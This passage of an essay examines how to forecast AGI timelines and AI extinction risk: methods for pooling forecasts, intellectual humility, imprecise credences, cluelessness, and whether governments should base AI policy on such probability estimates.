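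The superforecasters' misses are a good reason to trust other people more about next year's AI models, but a much weaker reason to adopt those people's views on extinction. The misses also can't justify an extinction estimate of 20%, because no weighted average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% exceeds 3%. Anyone who estimates 20% has to rely on arguments about AI, or on particular forecasters they trust more than the median expert.

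In a comment on the institute's summary of the 22-person study, one reader argued that those arguments are probably wrong because long arguments about the future usually are, and that their failure to convince careful sceptics with good records is strong evidence against them. The reader added that safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. The sceptics' doubt is a fair reason for the concerned group to lower its confidence, but only to the extent that the sceptics can recognise a good argument about AI, and their records were mostly on other subjects.

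### Averaging the forecasts

A reader who can't choose between forecasters may decide to average them. Suppose one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. The arithmetic mean is 10.5%. Statisticians often prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1/99 and 1/4:

√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050

Odds of 0.050 correspond to a probability of about 4.8%, less than half the arithmetic mean. The choice of method matters much less when the forecasts are close together. For the METR question, Rosenberg and colleagues pooled Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% by the geometric method and got 22.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 23.3%.

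The arithmetic mean is right for a reader who thinks the two forecasters' numbers are equally likely to be the one to use. The geometric mean of the odds treats the forecasts as two readings of the strength of the evidence and takes the midpoint between them. It also gives the same result whether the reader pools the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives, provided both forecasters give that evidence the same weight. Suppose both learn something that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their forecasts rise from 1% and 20% to 2.9% and 42.9%, and the geometric method gives 13.1% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 26.0% if the reader pools first and 22.9% if the forecasters update first.

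Under the geometric method, one extremely small probability can greatly lower the combined forecast. One sceptic in the follow-up study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.0000001%, and a concerned participant called Riley put it at 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 15%, but the geometric method gives about 0.002%. If Claire meant only "practically impossible", she could as easily have written 0.001%, which would have made the result about 0.2%, a hundred times higher.

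Both methods always give a number between the two forecasts, which is wrong if the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose they started from the same prior probability and then each learned something independent of what the other learned. The correct pooled odds are the product of their odds divided by the prior odds. For forecasts of 1% and 20%, the answer depends entirely on where they started:

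| Shared starting probability | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 1% |

In the first row, both forecasters found evidence that raised their estimates, so their combined evidence gives more reason to worry than either forecaster's alone. In the second, the forecaster at 1% learned nothing, so the other's forecast should stand. A reader can't tell which row applies from the two numbers alone, and for extinction through AI the forecasters don't even share a starting point.

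The arithmetic mean of 1% and 20% will get a Brier score 0.009 better than picking one of the two forecasters at random would get on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. This follows from the way the score squares errors, and it would be true even if both forecasters had chosen their numbers at random. Averaging is therefore a sensible hedge, but its benefit is no evidence that either forecaster knows anything.

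Large groups do better than individuals on ordinary questions because their separate errors cancel out, but errors that everyone shares remain. Suppose each forecaster's number is off by a shared error of 10 percentage points plus an independent one that is typically also 10 points. The expected squared error for the average of *n* forecasters is 10² + 10²/*n*, or 200 for one forecaster and 101 for a hundred. Adding more people cannot bring it below 100. We can't tell from the tournament's near-term results how large the shared error is for 2100.

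The essay *Is it so much to ask* is by someone who usually believes the aggregate forecast on Metaculus or a prediction market. The writer knew very little about subjects such as synthetic biology and wanted to rely on aggregates for existential risks too, but none of the available ones looked reliable, partly because people who forecast well over short periods may not do so over long ones. Pooling more forecasts from the same people would not remove that doubt.

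## What humility requires of a forecaster

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and "owning" them. People own a limitation if they accept that they have it, admit it when it matters, care about it, and regret it without turning hostile when someone points it out. Humility in this sense doesn't require forecasters to expect little change or to make no forecast, although even an average of many forecasts may be badly wrong about an unprecedented event.

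Humility requires a forecaster to respond to her limitations as well as notice them. One of their examples is a newly promoted associate dean who knows he is terrible at budgets, but overspends drastically and blames his staff or the recession. A forecaster behaves similarly if she says that nobody can see twenty years ahead and then advises a government as if she could. Cotra did better in Biological Anchors when she warned that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, because readers then knew which part of the forecast to trust least.

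Whitcomb and colleagues reject the common idea that humility means a low opinion of oneself. People can underrate their abilities and still be blind to their mistakes, and someone who thinks of little except their own limitations is servile rather than humble. A humble person should tend to hold each belief with the confidence the evidence merits, which may be very high. An astronomer who is 99.9% sure of next year's eclipse isn't arrogant. If she said 50% to seem modest, she would be misreporting the evidence.

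### Expecting little, or saying nothing

On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked in a tweet whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic, and answered "No". A week later its reporter Kelsey Piper listed what nobody yet knew, such as whether China could contain the outbreak and whether other countries would detect their first cases. She concluded that it was too soon to tell people not to worry. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker praises her humility. Piper saw that the evidence could not support a confident "no", though she didn't foresee the pandemic. The worst outcome she mentioned was tens of thousands of deaths, and millions of people died.

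Zucker chose this example after the event, and there must have been many scares in which "no" was the right answer. Zucker accepts that "things will carry on roughly as they are" is a reasonable default for most questions, but it is still a forecast and needs support like any other.

Zucker calls refusing to form a view a reflexive hedge, a way to avoid being wrong without committing to anything. That is too harsh on people who decline a question because it lies outside their competence, but people who have to act can't decline. A government that makes no preparations for AGI before 2036 is in effect betting that it won't arrive by then, even if no official has written down a probability.

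People who are 90% sure that AGI won't arrive for fifty years claim to know a great deal about how hard it is to build, as do people who are 90% sure it will arrive within five, although the longer forecast also sounds more cautious. The first group must be confident that five decades of research will fail to produce AGI, including the research that AI increasingly does itself. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, the first group would have to put it at about 0.2% and the second at about 37%. To say which group claims to know more, we would have to know what a person with no knowledge of the subject should believe.

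### Why ignorance does not fix a number

One answer comes from the principle of indifference, which Laplace's rule also relies on. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive within the next 100 years, but has no idea when, might consider every year equally likely. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 10%. But someone who doesn't know whether to think in years or decades might spread their belief evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, from 1 to 100 years. A wait of 1 to 10 years is then as likely as a wait of 10 to 100, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 50%.

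The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be, as a likelihood ratio, for each person to reach 90% confidence in each forecast.

| Forecast | Starting chance, even over years | Evidence needed | Starting chance, even over the logarithm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 5 years | 5% | 171 to 1 | 35% | 17 to 1 |
| No AGI for 50 years | 50% | 9 to 1 | 15% | 51 to 1 |

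For a person who treats every year alike, "within five years" is a much bolder forecast than "not for fifty years", and for the other person the reverse is true. Ignorance alone doesn't justify 90% confidence in either forecast, so both sides bear some of the burden of proof.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example of this problem in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. How likely is it that the next cube's edge will be no longer than 1 centimetre? If we spread our belief evenly over edge length, the answer is 1/2. But the cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and a 1-centimetre edge gives a face of 1 square centimetre, so spreading our belief evenly over area gives 1/4. Their volume is at most 8 cubic centimetres, and spreading our belief evenly over volume gives 1/8. The question is the same each time, and if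 we know nothing else about the cubes, we have no reason to prefer one quantity to another.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that some of these problems have a unique answer, because a person who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should give the same answer whatever the units. For a waiting time, this leads to the logarithmic spread. But that spread has no natural ends, and the choice of ends affects the result. If the longest possible wait is 1,000 years instead of 100, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 50% to 33%. Choosing the ends takes some knowledge of the subject, which the person was assumed not to have.

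### A range of probabilities, or none

One response is to stop asking for a single number. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for uncertain matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or "the obsolescence of a new invention".

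The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, a rational person should not have a precise credence. The set of all credences that the evidence doesn't exclude better represents their state of mind. This set is like a committee whose members each have a precise credence and revise it by Bayes' theorem. If the evidence about AGI by 2040 rules out anything below 10% or above 80%, the committee has members at every point in between.

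A forecaster who takes this view doesn't have to choose between the two ways of spreading belief over the waiting time, since the committee can include both. But if the committee's credences cover everything between 0 and 100%, even strong evidence leaves the range unchanged, because some member always started close enough to zero to stay near it. A range of 1% to 99%, by contrast, shifts to about 9% to 99.9% after evidence that favours AGI by 10 to 1. So a forecaster who wants to learn from the evidence has to exclude some credences at the start, and needs a reason for the limits she chooses.

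Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that ranges guide action badly. Suppose a woman who cares only about money knows that she will get two offers, one straight after the other, about whether it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Bet A looks good to anyone whose credence in rain is below 60%, and Bet B to anyone whose credence is above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence will find at least one of them attractive. But if her credence is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. So it seems she may refuse either bet, and therefore may refuse both and miss a certain $5.

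Defenders of ranges can add a rule to prevent this, but Elga finds a fault in each candidate. If the rule tells the bettor to use the midpoint of her range, 45%, she might as well have a precise credence. If refusing Bet A narrows her range to 60% and above, she has become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. And if the rule only forbids refusing both bets, she must take Bet B because she refused Bet A, although she could win or lose the same amounts on Bet B if she had never been offered Bet A.

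Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler shows that at least one version of the imprecise view satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, and says Elga gives no good reason for the stronger form. Much of the dispute is about whether an earlier choice can give someone who cares only about money a reason for a later one.

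Elga argues that rational credences must be precise, but he allows that two people with the same evidence may rationally have different ones. So even if he is right, a forecaster can act on 45% while admitting that the evidence would have supported 30% equally well.

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White raised a different objection, known as dilation. In White's example, a woman's credence in some statement is a range from 10% to 80%. A friend who knows whether the statement is true covers each face of a fair coin with a sticker. He writes the statement on one sticker and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin. Before it lands, her credence in heads is 50%. If the statement comes up, the coin has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so her credence in heads must match her credence in the statement, 10% to 80%. If the denial comes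 up, her credence in heads becomes 20% to 90%. Either way she moves from a precise 50% to a wide range, as she knew beforehand she would. This seems to break the rule that a rational person's expected future credence equals her present one.

Bradley and others defend imprecise credences against this objection. One reply, which Joyce developed, is that every member of the committee still obeys the rule. A member with a credence of 30% in the statement moves to 30% in heads if the statement comes up and to 70% if its denial does. Those outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 50%. This seems a good answer, and it makes the result less strange. The woman has learned that a question about a coin, which she understood well, now depends on one she understands badly. A forecaster's range may likewise widen for a good reason, for instance when she learns that the date of AGI depends on how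 governments will react.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers policymakers a simpler way to separate chance from ignorance. If you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, then what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known not to have one. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, but that assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

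The difference matters when people combine forecasts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is plain ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is evidence against one, a standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability. Lohn concedes that the answers may be no more accurate than the probabilities. Some of the rules for combining them can also give paradoxical results. But policymakers could tell from the answers whether an expert who says 20% has studied the matter or is mostly guessing.

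### Two kinds of cluelessness

A person may have no evidence on a question, or plenty of evidence that points in different directions. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes how this affects decisions. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of traffic, which may change who meets whom, which children are born and, eventually, much of history. But refusing to help could have equally large effects, and we have no reason to expect either set to be better. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks it reasonable to treat the unknown effects as cancelling out.

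Complex cluelessness arises when there are serious reasons on both sides of a question and no clear way to weigh them. Paying for mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also affect population growth, the economy and politics, and arguments differ on whether those effects would be good or bad. We can't assume the effects cancel out just because we don't know how to add them up.

Whether AGI will arrive on an odd or an even day of the month is a question of the simple kind, and 50% is about right. Whether restricting AI research would make a catastrophe less likely looks like the complex kind. A slower pace might give safety researchers more time, but restrictions might also concentrate power in a few companies or hold back defensive uses of AI. A small extra argument would be enough to decide between odd and even days, but it should leave someone who is unsure about the restrictions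 almost as unsure as before. Greaves considers using imprecise credences to represent this state, and this is probably where they are most useful.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

AI as Normal Technology applies doubts of this kind to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument of July 2024 has six steps:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate to people who could reasonably reject it.
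2. There are three ways to justify an estimate: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record.
3. No past case is similar enough to human extinction through AI to supply the odds.
4. No reliable theory supplies them either.
5. No record can show that a forecaster is good at estimating them.
6. So governments should not base policy on these estimates.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that it would describe present technology, not the systems people fear.

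For premise 4, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. These estimates are possible because asteroids are a purely physical system. Models of AI progress need far shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

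Premise 5 rests on a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score. These figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. But about 1,000 of those would have to concern events with a chance below 1%, and nobody has a record like that, so the premise still holds.

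Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI and partly because of the scoring. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that happens, so a cautious forecaster will lean upwards. There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low, such as the superforecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set such reasons aside because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

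Premise 2 is the weakest step. A policymaker can also judge the arguments for a risk directly, as people do when they decide whether a new kind of weapon is dangerous before anyone has used it. Such arguments may not justify an estimate of 3% over one of 1%, but they might justify treating the risk as too large to ignore.

### Alexander's defence, and the rejoinder

Some critics go further and say that probabilities of unique events are meaningless. Scott Alexander disagrees in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Suppose Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no good reason not to call such a number the chance of impeachment.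 Numbers are also clearer than words, since "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely.

This is convincing about impeachment, because Samotsvety's record is a reason to trust their 17%. Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He adds that 50% describes the balance between outcomes, not how much a person knows, so someone who knows nothing about a claim should say 50%. That can't be right as a general rule. Suppose one claim is that AGI will arrive by 2036, another that it will arrive between 2037 and 2046, and a third that it will arrive later or never. Someone who knows nothing about any of them would have to give each 50%, for a total of 150%.

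Alexander also objects to inferring safety from ignorance. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote about the "radical uncertainty" of a future with advanced AI, in an essay discussed in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023). Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would do, so we should "take the plunge". Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* reduces this to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

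To show what is wrong with it, Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, and someone could list a hundred possibilities, of which "they kill everyone" is one. It doesn't follow that the danger is 1%, because anyone could halve that figure by inventing another hundred harmless stories. A pessimist could likewise raise it by listing a hundred ways for the aliens to kill us. The cube factory has the same problem, with lengths and volumes in place of stories.

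Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, but they argue that these particular estimates are extremely unreliable and lack the justification that a policy needs. They also doubt that numbers make things clearer in practice. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* also rejects such numbers without defending the idea that probabilities are frequencies.

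Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't argue that AI must be safe because the risk is unknown, which would be a plain fallacy, but they do say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, as their newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He agrees that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asks why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

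Englander's objection is strong. If the sceptics' argument succeeds, it rules out their own prediction about restrictions along with everyone else's estimates. They could instead appeal to the principle that governments shouldn't limit freedom without good evidence. Someone else could reply that companies shouldn't expose people to a possible catastrophe without good evidence that it won't happen. Both are positions about who should bear a risk, and we can't choose between them just by being humble about forecasts.

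### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2026, suggest that governments should ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already do something similar when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Governments can begin at once on measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. Other policies depend on the timetable. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. For policies like these, Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumption about timing and say what evidence would make them reconsider. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems have been shown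 to do, even before the systems are on sale. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, although governments need to set up the programmes years ahead.

They give examples of evidence that should prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against making any of these an automatic trip wire. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. Experts also often disagree about what a threshold means when it arrives. After METR's report on Anthropic in late 2026, for example, forecasters disputed both the size of the speed-up and its cause.

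This approach reduces the need for precise forecasts but doesn't remove it. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2036, but is useless otherwise. It is worth the money if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. An official whose range is 10% to 40% can approve it without choosing a date or a single probability. But Davidson's base rates for the same period ran from 1% to 18%, and an official with only those would still have to judge whether the chance is above 5%. If the programme would prevent $200 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and even Davidson's lowest figure exceeds it.

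Sarma and colleagues recognise that preparation has its own drawbacks. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. They also admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, much of what they recommend will come too late. They add that conditional forecasts are more useful for decisions about preparation, because officials need to know how their own choices would change the odds.

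### A humble claim to authority

Suppose an AI researcher gives a 30% chance that AI will meet the LEAP panel's definition of AGI by the end of 2036. She could claim authority humbly in four ways.

A forecaster can state the scope of her forecast. If she gives a probability of 30%, she might say that she is assuming no government stops the largest training runs, and that she has studied training methods for years but takes her view of investment from other people. Readers then know not to rely on her for judgments about politics. Hinton's forecast about radiologists would have misled fewer people if he had limited it to what AI could see in a scan.

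She can give a range, perhaps 15% to 50%, to show which other probabilities she considers reasonable. She should still publish the 30%, because nobody can score a range for a single event. "15% to 50%" would fit whether or not AGI arrived by 2036.

A forecaster can name the conditions that would change her mind, and readers can check these long before 2036. If her credence is now 30%, she might say that some result has an even chance of occurring by 2028 and would raise her credence to 50%. The absence of that result must then lower her credence to 10%, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. If she would stay at 30% without the result, she is already contradicting herself.

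Finally, she can keep a dated public record of every forecast she has made, including those that failed and those she has withdrawn. This matters because readers can learn only from what a forecaster publishes. In early February 2020, Piper privately told her family to prepare for quarantine, but she held back in print, partly because she didn't want to sound alarmist.

None of this proves that a forecaster is sincere. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a greedy manager who acquires all the habits of humility because his company rewards them with promotion. A forecaster might do the same for her reputation. But if her scope is clear, her conditions are consistent and her record is complete, readers can judge her forecasts without knowing her motives.
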